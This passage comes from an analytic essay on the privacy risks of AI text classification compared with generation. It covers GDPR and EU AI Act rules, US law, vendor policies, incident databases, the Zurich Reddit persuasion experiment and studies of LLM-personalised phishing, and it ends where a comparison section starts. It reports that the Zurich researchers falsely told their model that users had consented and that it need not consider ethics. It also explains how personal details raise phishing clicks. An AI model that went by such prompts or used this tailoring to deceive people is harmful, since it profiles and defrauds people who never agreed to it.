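Residents whose letters a council tags, scores and ranks have agreed to very little of this. A woman who writes that her boiler has failed wants someone to read her letter and send a plumber. She probably doesn't mind if software forwards it to the housing department, as a clerk would have done. She hasn't told the council that she is a single parent or short of money, and she may not realise that software could infer either from her letter.

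### What a letter-writer agrees to

Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), consent has to be freely given, specific and informed. Sending a letter can't give that kind of consent for facts the letter doesn't state. People decide what to reveal based on their own words, but a model combines those words with what it has learned from millions of other people. It may also combine several letters. A resident who writes to the council about Friday parking in March and weekend burials in June hasn't chosen to disclose his religion, even though the two letters together may suggest it.

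Some letters to a council are mainly about someone other than the writer. If a man complains that his neighbour shouts at her children every night, software may tag her household as "at risk", although she has never written to the council herself.

Organisations that scan public posts often argue that people give up their privacy by publishing them. Britain's data protection regulator rejected that argument from Samaritans, and the EU's Court of Justice reached a similar conclusion in 2024 (case C-446/21). Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner, had mentioned his sexual orientation at a public event. The court held that this did not entitle Facebook's owner, Meta, to use other data about his sexual orientation to choose ads for him.

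Asking for fresh consent at every step would not work well either. Most people click through consent requests, and a resident with no heating can't realistically refuse the council's terms. The GDPR discourages public authorities from relying on consent for this reason, so a council normally relies on its legal duties instead. The resident's main protection is the rule against reusing personal data for a purpose incompatible with the original one. Sending her boiler letter to the housing team fits the purpose for which she wrote it, but searching five years of repair requests for tenants who might fall behind on rent probably doesn't.

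### What people foresee and what they accept

People are bad at predicting what a model can infer from their words. Wang, Taft and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond PII*, showed 240 American adults four short comments each. A language model could infer one fact about the invented author of each comment. For every comment, participants rated how likely a model was to infer each of eight attributes, such as age, income and occupation. Answers of "likely" and "very likely" both counted as a yes, so random answers would identify the right attribute 40% of the time. Participants identified it 48% of the time. Only 8% got all four right, compared with about 3% expected from random answers, and 14% missed all four, compared with about 13%.

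Participants did best on location and relationship status, at over 60%, and worst on occupation, at 21%. The model inferred that one commenter drove a taxi because the comment mentioned that "folks respected me driving them around more". People who used chatbots every day did no better than people who rarely did. Participants also suspected inferences that the model could not make, so a general warning to be careful might lead many people to hide the wrong things.

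The researchers then told participants which fact the model had inferred and asked them to rewrite the comment to hide it. Only 28% of the rewrites worked. One participant changed the taxi driver's phrase to say he gave people rides, which hid nothing. ChatGPT succeeded half the time with the same simple instructions.

The comments were synthetic, and people may take more care with their own secrets. But the participants knew that the study was about privacy and that each comment might give something away, which someone writing to a council isn't thinking about. Most readers would therefore learn little from a notice saying "we may infer information from your messages", even though it would be accurate.

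People may not object to an inference once they see it. In *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026) had 18 regular ChatGPT users upload their chat histories to a tool that listed what a model could infer about them and the messages behind each inference. Across the 215 inferences they rated, participants were more often curious than upset, and their average comfort was 4.0 out of 5, but 14 of the 18 were uneasy about at least one inference.

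Participants were uncomfortable with both inaccurate and accurate inferences. They rated 22 as inaccurate and uncomfortable, including one that attributed a detail in a pasted job advertisement to the applicant. They rated another 15 as accurate and uncomfortable, including one about gender identity, which the participant considered sensitive in the current political climate.

Comfort also depended on who would use the inference. It averaged 3.75 out of 5 for the AI company improving its conversations, 2.58 for advertisers and 2.34 for outside tools that act on the user's behalf. One participant thought that help with emails was worth the loss of privacy, and that using the service meant accepting that trade. However, Monteiro and colleagues found that people didn't see every prompt as permission to make lasting inferences about them. Several wanted such inferences to expire when the task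 was finished.

The sample was small, younger than average and very familiar with AI. Everyone in it had chosen to use ChatGPT and got something in return, while the council's residents never chose its software. The residents are in a similar position to people whose data has reached an advertiser, so 2.58 may be a better guide to their feelings than 3.75. They would presumably be happier if the council used the inference to fix a boiler sooner.

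### The AI Act's exemption for sorting documents

Because consent covers so little, the people classified depend mostly on rules about what organisations may do. Annex III of the EU's AI Act lists uses in eight areas, including employment, policing and essential public services. Software meant for a listed use normally counts as high-risk, so its supplier must test it, document it and make human oversight possible.

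Article 6(3), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 6*, exempts software that would otherwise be on the list but poses no significant risk, for example because it performs "a narrow procedural task". Recital 53 in the Act's preamble gives the example of a system that classifies incoming documents into categories. The council's topic tagger does almost exactly this. But the exemption never applies to a system that profiles people.

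The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published in May 2026, explain these rules with examples, including one about visa applications. Software that scans each file, sorts the papers into fixed folders such as "identity documents" and "travel itinerary", and marks exact duplicates could still qualify for the exemption. It would lose the exemption if it hid documents, ranked them by merit, labelled any of them "useful" or "less useful", or commented on whether the applicant was credible. Unlike "travel itinerary", which describes the document, "less useful" is a judgment that an official would otherwise have to make, and an official in a hurry may never open papers marked that way.

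Suppliers might try to avoid the rules by dividing the work among modules. One module could tag letters, a second could count each person's tags and a third could sort people by the count, so that each step looks clerical. Under the draft, linked modules or AI agents that work together count as one system if their combined output materially influences a decision about someone.

Adding a human reviewer doesn't lower a system's risk tier either. The European Commission says human oversight is one of the duties attached to high-risk systems, so it can't also exempt a system from that category. The reviewer's role matters only as evidence that the software does preparatory work, such as finding the relevant legal provisions, and leaves the assessment of the case to the official. This is a better test than asking who signs the decision, because a recruiter may sign every rejection after reading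 only the top 50 applications.

The Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as health, finances, reliability or behaviour. Grouping people by age or sex isn't necessarily profiling if nobody draws conclusions from it. Customs software that estimates which shipments break the rules doesn't profile anyone, because it assesses goods. A tool that checks whether a company's hiring decisions depart from its past practice might normally be exempt from the high-risk category, but it becomes high-risk if it also evaluates the recruiters.

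If the council is in Ireland, where the Act applies, and uses a language model on applications for rent support, a public benefit on the list, the draft would probably lead to these results.

| What the software does | Likely status |
|---|---|
| Files papers under "payslip", "lease" or "letter" | Exempt |
| Returns forms that have an empty box | Exempt |
| Finds the rules on rent support for the official | Exempt |
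| Polishes the wording of a decision that an official has already written | Exempt |
| Marks a payslip "less useful" | High-risk |
| Orders applications by how strong they look | High-risk |
| Predicts which applicants will get into debt | High-risk, because it profiles people |

The Act exempts the only task in the table that produces new prose but not a two-word label on a payslip, so its drafters evidently didn't rank uses by the amount of text produced.

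Profiling removes the exemption only for software on the list of high-risk uses, and that list is exhaustive. It includes ranking emergency calls but not ranking complaints about bins, so the council could score the mood of everyone who wrote about bins and keep the scores for years without triggering the high-risk rules.

Before the sale, suppliers also decide for themselves whether they qualify for the exemption, based on the intended use. A supplier of a topic tagger can't know that an official will one day sort the tags by resident. If a customer changes a system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk, the Act transfers the supplier's duties to the customer, but someone has to notice the change first.

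### Angry typing and angry emails

The Act bans AI that infers people's emotions at work or in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The European Commission's *AI Act*, an overview of the law, lists this among nine banned practices. The article that contains the ban doesn't mention biometric data, but the Act defines an emotion recognition system as one that relies on such data. In guidelines from February 2025, the Commission interpreted the ban as applying only to systems that use biometric data. It would therefore cover software that infers emotion from how a person types, because typing rhythm is biometric, but not software that infers emotion from the wording of a text.

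An employer in the EU may not use the way employees type to judge how angry they are, but may score how angry the text of their emails sounds. If the employer uses those scores to monitor or evaluate staff, the tool could still fall under the employment part of the high-risk list, which would subject it to conditions but not a ban.

The Act's reasons for the ban include doubts about the science, since people express emotions differently across cultures and situations. Those doubts apply to writing too. Language models averaged an F1 score of only 0.40 when guessing the emotions behind people's posts, so accuracy is no obvious reason to treat words more leniently than voices. A better reason for leniency is that people usually have more control over their words than over their faces.

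### Which dates apply

The high-risk rules don't apply yet. The Act originally set a date of 2 August 2026 for listed uses, but the EU had approved amendments by the end of June, as EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) reported. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note last updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery. The rules were delayed partly because the technical standards that suppliers need were late.

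The guidelines are late too, as the Act required them by 2 February 2026. The Commission published a draft on 19 May and took comments until 23 July. In September its help page, *Guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, still described them as a draft. The Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on high-risk AI* (2026), a companion document on general principles, makes clear that the final version won't bind the courts.

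Some rules on generation apply earlier. According to the *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, even generators already on the market before August 2026 had to meet the Act's transparency rules by 2 December 2026. These rules require suppliers to mark synthetic text, images and sound as artificial. A new ban on AI that creates non-consensual sexual images also takes effect in December 2026. That ban deserved priority, because the harm is severe and the apps already exist. But people whose rental applications are ranked by AI have to wait another year for any protection from the Act.

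From December 2027, public bodies and some other deployers must assess how a listed system could affect people's rights before they use it. The Commission has drafted a form for this assessment and is taking comments until 15 January 2027, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Deployers will also have to tell people when a listed system makes or assists decisions about them, which may be how many of them first learn that such software exists.

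### Inferred facts in the EU's courts

The GDPR already applies to classifying people's content, including the letters about bins. With listed exceptions, it prohibits using data that reveals sensitive attributes such as religion, health or sexual orientation. The Court of Justice has ruled that this protection extends to sensitive facts inferred from other data.

The first case (C-184/20, 2022) came from Lithuania, where an anti-corruption law made some officials and heads of publicly funded bodies declare their interests online, including their partner's name. A name isn't sensitive by itself, but the court held that publishing it counted as processing sensitive data because a reader could infer a person's sexual orientation from it.

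A year later, in a dispute between Meta and Germany's competition authority (C-252/21), the court considered Meta's records of visits to other companies' websites and apps, such as dating services. It held that such records can be sensitive data even if what they suggest about a person is wrong, and even if the company wasn't trying to learn anything sensitive.

The GDPR goes further than the AI Act's profiling rule, which depends on the system's objective. A council's table of tags built only to help clerks find old letters may not count as profiling under the Act. But if the tags reveal a resident's religion, they could count as religious data under the GDPR, whatever the council intended.

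Neither ruling sets a probability at which a clue counts as revealing something. In the earlier example, the Friday parking tag raised the chance that a resident was Muslim from 5% to 21%, and all three tags together raised it to 76%. If 21% were enough, almost any record could be sensitive data, and the council would have trouble keeping even an address book. If the threshold were 95%, most inferences that advertisers and governments act on would not be covered. A sensible court would probably also consider what the organisation does with the records.

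In the third case (C-634/21, 2023), a lender refused a German woman a loan after SCHUFA, a credit agency, supplied a low score. SCHUFA argued that it only provided a number and the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The GDPR generally forbids decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly serious effects, unless a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents.

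Workday makes a similar argument about employers in its American case, but that argument would be harder to make in Luxembourg. It is less clear whether a place in a queue has a "similarly serious" effect. Delaying a pothole complaint by three weeks surely doesn't, but leaving someone without heating for three weeks in January might.

Residents can also use the GDPR to find out what the council holds about them. In an earlier case about exam papers (C-434/16), the court decided that an examiner's comments are the candidate's personal data because they express an opinion about the candidate. The same reasoning should cover a mood score or the tag "vulnerable". A resident can ask for a copy of these records, but she is unlikely to do so unless she suspects they exist.

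#### Proposals to narrow the rules

Companies complain that a broad reading of sensitive data makes ordinary record-keeping risky, and the threshold problem gives that complaint some merit. In November 2025 the Commission proposed changes to the GDPR. An earlier leaked draft would have limited the special protection to data that reveals a sensitive attribute directly, which would have undone much of the Lithuanian ruling. The published proposal dropped that change, but it would still give AI developers more freedom to handle sensitive data that remains in their training material and make it easier to use fully automated decisions for contracts.

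Britain kept its own copy of the GDPR after leaving the EU and loosened it in 2025. The new law allows fully automated decisions in most cases if the organisation tells people and lets them contest the result, but it keeps the stricter rule for decisions that use sensitive data. A British council that ranked letters by topic would face fewer restrictions than one whose tags revealed residents' religion.

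### The United States

The United States has no general federal law against inferring facts about people, but it does have federal laws that cover particular uses and holders of data. The Fair Credit Reporting Act lets people see and dispute reports used for credit, insurance or hiring, and the lawsuit against Eightfold will test whether an applicant's score counts as such a report. The main health privacy law binds doctors and insurers, so it doesn't apply when a retailer infers from purchases that a customer is pregnant.

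Civil rights laws prohibit discrimination in hiring, lending and housing, whether or not software is involved. But in April 2025 President Trump told federal agencies to stop prioritising cases that rest on unequal outcomes without proof of intent, and unequal outcomes are usually the only evidence that a ranking system is biased.

The Privacy Act of 1974 restricts the records federal agencies can keep of how people exercise their right to free speech. It offers limited protection against lists of ICE's critics, because it has an exception for law enforcement and covers only citizens and permanent residents. It doesn't cover student-visa holders, who have the most to fear from such lists.

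Some states have filled part of the gap. California's privacy law covers inferences that a business uses to build a profile, and in 2022 the state's attorney general confirmed that people can ask to see them. From January 2027, Californian businesses that use automated tools for significant decisions, such as hiring, must tell people beforehand and often let them opt out. However, the rule covers only tools that replace or largely replace human judgment, so an employer can avoid it by having a reviewer who understands the score, considers other information and can overrule the score. Under the Commission's draft, such a reviewer would not change the tool's tier.

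Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell workers when they use AI in hiring and similar decisions, and has barred employers from using zip codes as a proxy for race and other protected traits. In 2024 Colorado passed a broader law on AI in decisions such as hiring and housing, then postponed it before it took effect. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, so it is risky to rely on any of them for long.

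California's privacy law applies to businesses, not public bodies, so it wouldn't cover a city council that scored residents' letters. The Constitution forbids governments from discriminating by race, but a resident would generally have to prove that the council meant to discriminate.

### What the AI companies forbid

Some AI companies' written policies are stricter than American law. The version of OpenAI's usage policies effective from 20 November 2026 forbids customers to evaluate or classify people by their social behaviour, personal traits or biometric data. The ban expressly includes profiling and inferring sensitive attributes. A developer who has read only OpenAI's advice that narrow outputs lower the risk could easily miss this ban.

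OpenAI also bans inferring people's emotions at work and in schools, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban isn't limited to biometric data, and OpenAI's *Complying with the EU AI Act's Prohibited Practices Requirements* doesn't mention that limit when it summarizes the EU's rule. An employer who used an OpenAI model to score the emotions in staff emails would therefore break OpenAI's terms, even where the EU's ban wouldn't apply.

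OpenAI's *Political campaigning restrictions* ban campaigns from using its tools either to write messages or to work out which voter should get which message.

Taken literally, the ban on classifying individuals would also stop some useful work. A council that flags residents who seem suicidal is classifying people by a personal trait to help them. OpenAI can grant exceptions to specific partners, but a small council may not know to ask for one, or may ignore the rule because its purpose is kind.

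OpenAI separately requires human review of high-stakes steps in areas such as housing, employment and essential government services. This covers steps that materially affect someone's access to services, which could include their place in a queue. But the policy doesn't specify whether the reviewer must see the letters at the bottom of the queue.

Other companies' policies differ from OpenAI's. Anthropic's usage policy of September 2025 banned scoring people on trustworthiness or social behaviour without their knowledge or consent, as well as most emotion recognition. In 2025, Microsoft's code of conduct for its AI services banned social scoring and predictive profiling that would lead to unfair or harmful treatment. Both policies would probably allow the council's suicide flag if the council told residents about it and used it only to phone them sooner, but OpenAI's, read literally, would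 not.

Microsoft's approach comes closest to addressing what matters to the person classified, but it is the hardest to enforce because the company would have to know what happened after the label left its servers.

### How a company could notice a breach

OpenAI says that it monitors use and enforces its policies, but doesn't describe how it would spot a customer that classifies people. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) notes that websites and online platforms have a history of enforcing their acceptable use policies unevenly. This ban is harder to enforce than most, because neither the input letters nor the output labels need to contain anything offensive.

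The list of labels is probably the best clue. A developer who restricts a model to fixed answers sends the permitted answers with the request, so OpenAI could search those lists for words like "pregnant", "Muslim" or "union member" without reading the text being classified. This would catch careless customers and honest ones who didn't know the rule. A customer who wanted to hide could rename the labels A, B and C, but the instructions would still have to tell the model what each label meant.

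This kind of search wouldn't find the council's three innocuous tags. The model labels each letter by topic, which is allowed. The profile appears only when someone sorts a spreadsheet on the council's own computer.

Looking for breaches is also a classification task with a low base rate. Suppose a company has 200,000 business customers and 1% of them (2,000) classify people in banned ways. A detector with 70% recall and a 3% false positive rate would flag 1,400 of these and 5,940 others, so only about 19% of the flagged customers would be in breach. At three hours per case, checking all 7,340 would take about 22,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly 12 full-time staff. A company of OpenAI's size could afford that, so cost is a weak excuse for not looking.

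Privacy is a better objection, because reviewers checking a flagged customer might have to read residents' letters, exposing the letters to more strangers. Some business customers also pay for arrangements in which the company keeps no record of their requests, and no supplier monitors a customer that runs an open-weight model on its own machines.

A company could instead require any customer that processes large amounts of other people's writing to state which labels it uses, whether it stores them under a person's name and who can see them. Some customers would lie, but a false written statement would give a regulator or a court evidence. OpenAI also has a way for the public to report misuse, but it is of little use to residents who never see their labels. The clerks who work with the labels every day are more likely to know that something is wrong.

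## How the harms of generation compare

Most AI harms that reach the news come from generated content. The AI Incident Database is a public archive of press reports about AI going wrong, and the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to classify the incidents. By the tracker's count, systems that make video, voices or images now account for around half of all reported incidents. The share involving fraud, scams or targeted manipulation rose every year from 2021 to 2025. In an older version of the tracker, 57% of 2025's incidents were attributed to malicious actors, compared with 35% across all years.

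*What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (Booth, 2026) reports that self-driving cars, facial recognition and content moderation were among the systems most often cited in the record before 2023, and the last two are classifiers. Since then, deepfake videos, which show real people doing or saying things they never did, have been cited more often than all three combined.

Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, went through 499 reported incidents involving generative AI. They coded the harm in each one, its cause and the people it affected. These were the five most common causes (an incident can have more than one):

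| Cause | Incidents | Typical case |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 198 | A scammer imitates a company's chief executive |
| Problematic collection or use of data | 86 | A developer trains a model on text scraped without permission |
| Undisclosed or unwelcome use | 80 | A student hands in an AI-written essay |
| Hallucination, in which the model invents facts | 56 | A lawyer cites court cases that don't exist |
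| Failure to meet the expectations of the setting | 36 | A chatbot answers in gibberish |

The first row matters less for risk tiers than its size suggests, because scammers ignore the rules. Tiers affect organisations that follow them, such as the council, whose drafting tool is much more likely to invent a fact than to clone the mayor's voice.

Most of the harm fell on people who had never used the system at fault, such as the woman in a fake video or the magazine editors who had to go through AI-written submissions. So with generation, as with classification, the people affected mostly didn't choose to be involved. Li and colleagues contrast their result with an analysis of 639 incidents involving all kinds of AI, which found that the vast majority harmed the person interacting with the system. The difference could mean that older kinds of AI, which mostly sort and predict, rarely hurt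 bystanders, or that the bystanders never learned they had been harmed.

### Harms that a label can't cause

Some of the gravest harms in these records require a system that generates content. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) groups the 148 entries that the database added between May and July 2026 by theme. Twelve concern fake sexual images and related abuse, and in several of them students allegedly made nude pictures of their classmates. In an earlier roundup, Atherton pointed out that whether such an image is authentic can matter less than the damage from making and sharing it. If a girl's classmates have all seen the picture, it helps her little that they know it's fake. Deleting it doesn't help much either, because other people have copies.

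These images are also easy to make in bulk. In late December 2025, an update to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, let users sexualize photographs of real women and minors. Booth cites an estimate of 6,700 such images an hour. Malaysia and Indonesia blocked the chatbot. xAI then limited its image tools to paying subscribers and said it had blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothing.

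Generated code can be used to break into computers. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that it had intercepted a large cyberattack that used Claude Code, its programming assistant, and by July 2026 the Incident Database had an entry for ransomware driven by a language model. The worst case AI companies worry about is a model helping somebody build a weapon that could kill thousands. A model that can only output labels such as "housing" or "roads" can't be used for any of these things.

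Incident counts understate that last danger because they only include things that have happened. Suppose there were a 1% chance each year that a model helped someone kill 100,000 people. The expected toll would be 1,000 deaths a year, but the chance that ten years of records contained no such event would be 0.99<sup>10</sup>, or about 90%.

The nearest counterpart in classification is a label that someone with weapons acts on. One of Atherton's 148 entries concerns a US strike on an Iranian primary school in February 2026, in which an AI-enabled targeting system was reportedly implicated. How much the software contributed is disputed. If it did contribute, children died partly because a building was wrongly labeled, and a filter for dangerous text would not have caught the error.

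### How a harm gets into the database

The MIT AI Risk Repository warns that its data depends on voluntary reports and is "inevitably subject to some degree of sampling bias". The bias can be large. Fourteen of the 25 entries on political manipulation that Atherton listed for May to July 2026 are about Kosovo, which has fewer than two million people. Atherton had searched older local coverage because of reports of fake videos around an election there. Atherton says such clusters don't measure how often harms occur.

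A similar search would turn up few people whom software had ranked too low, because a newspaper can't report a harm that nobody noticed. If $G$ and $C$ are the true numbers of harms from generation and classification, and $\rho_G$ and $\rho_C$ are the shares that reach the database, then

$$\frac{\text{reported harms from generation}}{\text{reported harms from classification}} = \frac{G}{C} \times \frac{\rho_G}{\rho_C}$$

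A harm reaches the database only if the victim learns of it and complains, a journalist covers the complaint and somebody submits the article. Suppose 80% of people in a sexual deepfake find out, 30% of those complain, journalists cover 10% of the complaints and half the articles are submitted. Then the share of these harms that reaches the database, $\rho_G$, is 1.2%. Suppose that only 1% of people harmed by a ranking find out and 10% of those complain, and that the last two steps are the same. Then $\rho_C$ is 0.005%, 240 times smaller. If the database held ten generation incidents for every classification incident, there would be 24 actual classification harms for every generation harm.

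These rates are invented, and anyone could use the same arithmetic to defend a claim about any hidden harm. It shows only that we can't tell from the counts which harm is more common. Evidence that hidden harms exist has to come from people who gain access to a system's internal records, as Obermeyer and colleagues did with the hospital's. Harms from generation also go unreported. Scam victims are often too ashamed to complain, and many fake images circulate only in private chats. Booth reports that more than a third of incidents since 2023 involved an unknown AI developer, partly because nobody can tell which tool a scammer used.

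Each entry also counts once, however many people it affects. In the same batch, one entry covers a Washington man who lost $13,000 to a fake version of his daughter's voice, and another covers more than 8,000 Discord users whom the platform's moderation software reportedly banned by mistake over harmless images. The lawsuit accusing Eightfold of secretly scoring job applicants is also one entry. Some generation entries are large too, including a scam network spread over 15,500 web domains. But classifiers routinely process everybody in a system. The British benefits scanner described earlier reads about 25,000 letters a day, and would still be a single entry if it missed people in danger.

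The number of incidents also depends on the counting method. The AI Incident Database had reached entry 1,618 by the end of July 2026. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that gathers events automatically from the news. It listed about 19,349 incidents and hazards in late November, roughly 12 times as many.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reviewed entries in the AI Incident Database to work out how AI causes harm. It found that the risk of harm correlated only weakly with a model's capability, and that many cases involved single-purpose systems. That undermines the assumption that narrow tools are safe, although a review of this kind can't establish how often they cause harm.

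#### A classifier that counts AI harms

The tracker behind the figure of "around half" is itself a text classifier. In MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two human experts and eight language models each rated ten incidents. The experts' agreement on the severity of the harms was 0.31, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their agreement on the risk tier each incident would have under the EU's AI Act was 0.56, but four of the eight models agreed with the experts less often than chance would predict.

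Clearer instructions raised the best model to the human level. But the team developed those instructions on the same ten incidents and plans to check them on new ones. The test also didn't cover the label for a system's purpose, and the claim about video, voice and image generators relies on that label.

I still trust the broad trend, since a deepfake is easy to recognise from a news story and errors can cancel out in totals. In the test of risk tiers, 43% of the models' errors were too high and 57% too low. But experts who have read the same reports can barely agree on how bad a harm was, so this data can't support a precise ranking of AI uses by severity.

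### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against predictive AI

Some researchers think the usual ranking is backwards. In *AI Snake Oil*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) distinguish generative AI from predictive AI, which forecasts what will happen to people or what they will do. They consider generative AI immature and easy to misuse, but they think its progress is real and are cautiously optimistic about it. They argue that predictive AI "often does not work at all".

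One of their cases involves an 85-year-old American woman whose insurer used software that predicted she would need 17 days of care. The insurer stopped paying after 17 days, although she was still in severe pain and couldn't push a walker without help. In another, Allstate proposed a pricing model in Maryland that would have sharply raised premiums for a group of customers in which people over 62 were heavily overrepresented, possibly because older people shop around less. The state rejected it.

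Narayanan and Kapoor think many of these flaws are inherent, and they explain why with an example of three defendants awaiting trial. All three have the same age, criminal record and family history, so the software gives them the same score. One is deeply remorseful, the police arrested another by mistake, and the third intends to finish the crime. If only the third will reoffend, the best possible score for each is 33%, and any threshold either jails all three or releases all three. More computing power doesn't help, because the data doesn't include what makes the third defendant different.

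They also point out that people change their behaviour to get a better score. One proposed system would have given kidneys first to the patients likely to live longest after a transplant. That would have favoured patients whose kidneys failed while they were young, and so given young people less reason to look after their kidneys. Patients and doctors who helped design the system spotted the problem, and the planners dropped the proposal. When a government uses a scoring system, the people it scores can't go elsewhere.

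#### Where the argument stops

This argument applies to forecasts, and tagging text usually isn't forecasting. A clerk can check today whether a letter is about damp, but nobody can check on the day of the hearing whether a defendant will reoffend. The criticism therefore doesn't apply to the council's topic tagger. A mood score is an intermediate case, because the resident's mood is a present fact but only she knows it. Whether a ranking is a forecast depends on its target. The hospital software predicted next year's costs, which is a forecast, while software that looks for the words "I smell gas" predicts very little.

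A poor forecast can also be better than the human judgment it replaces. Jon Kleinberg and colleagues trained a model on records of arrests in New York City and estimated in 2018 that following its predictions could have cut missed court dates by up to about 25% without jailing more people. This result came from a simulation that had to estimate how jailed defendants would have behaved if released. Narayanan and Kapoor may still be right that such tools are only slightly better than random guessing, but a judge who has two minutes for each case may be no better.

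The two kinds of AI have also become less distinct since the book came out, because the language model that drafts the council's replies can score its letters too. Using a language model for scoring helps with tasks where the answer is in the text, but it doesn't help with the three defendants.

Narayanan and Kapoor also leave out the harms of accurate classification. They condemn predictive AI largely because it makes wrong predictions about people, but a government that tags its critics does more damage when its tags are more accurate. Their argument therefore gives good reason to worry about software that decides who is released or insured, but much less reason to worry about a table that accurately records what everybody has complained about.

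### The University of Zurich's experiment on Reddit

In November 2024, researchers at the University of Zurich began combining classification and generation on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost four million members. People post opinions there for others to argue against, and award a "delta" to replies that convince them. According to the researchers' draft, *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), they used software to reply to 1,061 posts over four months without telling anyone that the replies came from software.

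Their system discarded posts that required knowledge of events after 2023, then assigned each remaining post at random to one of three groups. In the generic group, language models saw only the post. In the personalized group, another model first read the author's last 100 posts and comments and inferred their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. In the third group, a model trained on past prize-winning comments imitated the forum's style. For each post, the system wrote 16 replies, and another model picked a winner in a knockout tournament. A researcher read the winning reply before it was posted, usually after a delay of about 15 minutes to make it look human.

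More than half of the posts were later deleted, which left 478 for analysis.

| Comments | Share that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| AI, personalized | 18% | 13% to 25% |
| AI, generic | 17% | 12% to 23% |
| AI, forum style | 9% | 5% to 14% |
| Human users | 3% | 2% to 3% |

The gap between the AI and the human users is large, though it may slightly overstate the AI's advantage because the system chose which posts it could answer. A delta also doesn't prove that anyone still held the new view a week later. But the result didn't change when the researchers accounted for how quickly each comment appeared.

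Profiling the authors made a difference of only about one percentage point, though with about 160 posts in each group, the result is compatible with anything from a loss of 7 points to a gain of nearly 10. Later work points the same way. *AI can change political opinions* (Petrova, 2025) summarises two large studies in *Science* and *Nature* in which chatbots changed people's minds by flooding them with facts, some of them invented, rather than by tailoring arguments to the person. In debates about public policy, then, persuasion comes mostly from the generated text rather than from profiling, which is good evidence for treating generation as riskier than classification.

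The researchers still profiled people, whether or not the profiling worked. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* reproduces the instructions they gave the model. For age, gender, ethnicity and politics, the model had to choose from a short list, such as "progressive, conservative, centrist, unknown". Developers' guidance treats this kind of closed output as low risk. The researchers also told the model that the users had given informed consent, which was false, and that it need not worry about ethics or privacy. They read every generated comment to check that it was harmless, but their draft describes no such check on the labels.

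#### How the forum and the university reacted

The forum's moderators made the experiment public in April 2025. According to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), they said the accounts had posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's ban on AI comments, but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it and that disclosure would have made the study impossible.

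According to the moderators, the university had issued a formal warning to the lead researcher but at first judged the risks minimal and declined to block publication. Reddit then announced that it would make legal demands, and the researchers decided not to publish. The university told 404 Media that its ethics committee had advised the researchers beforehand to inform participants as much as possible and to follow the platform's rules. That advice wasn't binding. The moderators also complained, in a statement copied by the AI Incident Database, that the team had switched to personalized arguments without going back to the ethics committee.

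Most of the anger was about the fake personas, which users could see for themselves because the moderators had listed the accounts. Users couldn't tell from an account name which ethnicity or political view the software had assigned to them.

### Scams built from public posts

Knowing the target matters far more in fraud than in debate, because a scam email works by looking as if it comes from someone who knows you. *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam et al., 2026) tested this on 7,700 people using phishing messages, which try to trick people into clicking a link or handing over information. The researchers' software searched the web for each person's email address and used what it found to write them a message. Almost three times as many people clicked on these messages as on generic ones.

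The gap was about the same whether a person or a language model had written the generic messages, so fluent AI prose by itself seems to have added little, and most of the extra clicks came from the personal details. A skilled fraudster could always have written tailored messages by hand, but the software did it for about three cents each. Suppose a fraudster writes to 10,000 people and 2% of them would click on a generic message. Tailoring costs about $300 and raises clicks from 200 to nearly 600, or around 75 cents per extra click.

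Social media makes the search easier. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2026) collected 3,268 public Instagram posts from 200 accounts and found that 10 to 15 posts per person were enough, with most of the useful information coming from the first few. Language models used these posts to write about 18,000 scam emails, which the researchers compared with 4,000 real phishing messages. The AI's emails were more personal and believable, and people who read them were less suspicious. The researchers never sent the emails to the Instagram users, so the study measures how convincing the emails looked, while Czybik and colleagues measured what people did.

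The Instagram study also shows what each task contributed. A typical profile mentioned eight or nine people, places or organisations. A typical email mentioned 17 to 50, most of which the model had made up. Only one or two details, such as a hobby or a recent trip, came from the target, but they made the invented ones believable.

Neither task would have achieved this alone. Listing people's hobbies doesn't steal anything from them, and generic scams written by AI did no better than those written by people. A rule that rates each task separately would not account for the danger, as with the friendly chatbot that coaxed facts out of its users.

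This changes how dangerous the council's own records are. Its table of topic tags lists who has reported damp, who is behind on rent and who asked about a funeral. A thief would have one true fact about every resident who had written in, already sorted by subject. A message that begins "About your damp repair" and asks for bank details to pay compensation would fool many careful people. A fraudster would not need the full dossiers that Paleka and colleagues' agent produced.

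### Four uses compared

We can now use the five questions about severity, reach, likelihood, visibility and reversibility to compare four things the council might do with its 10,000 letters a month. For the drafted replies, we assume the model makes a mistake in 5% of drafts and the clerks catch nine out of ten of those mistakes, which leaves 50 wrong letters a month. The other figures come from the earlier examples. For the mood score, the council uses the crisis detector and keeps its flags in residents' files.

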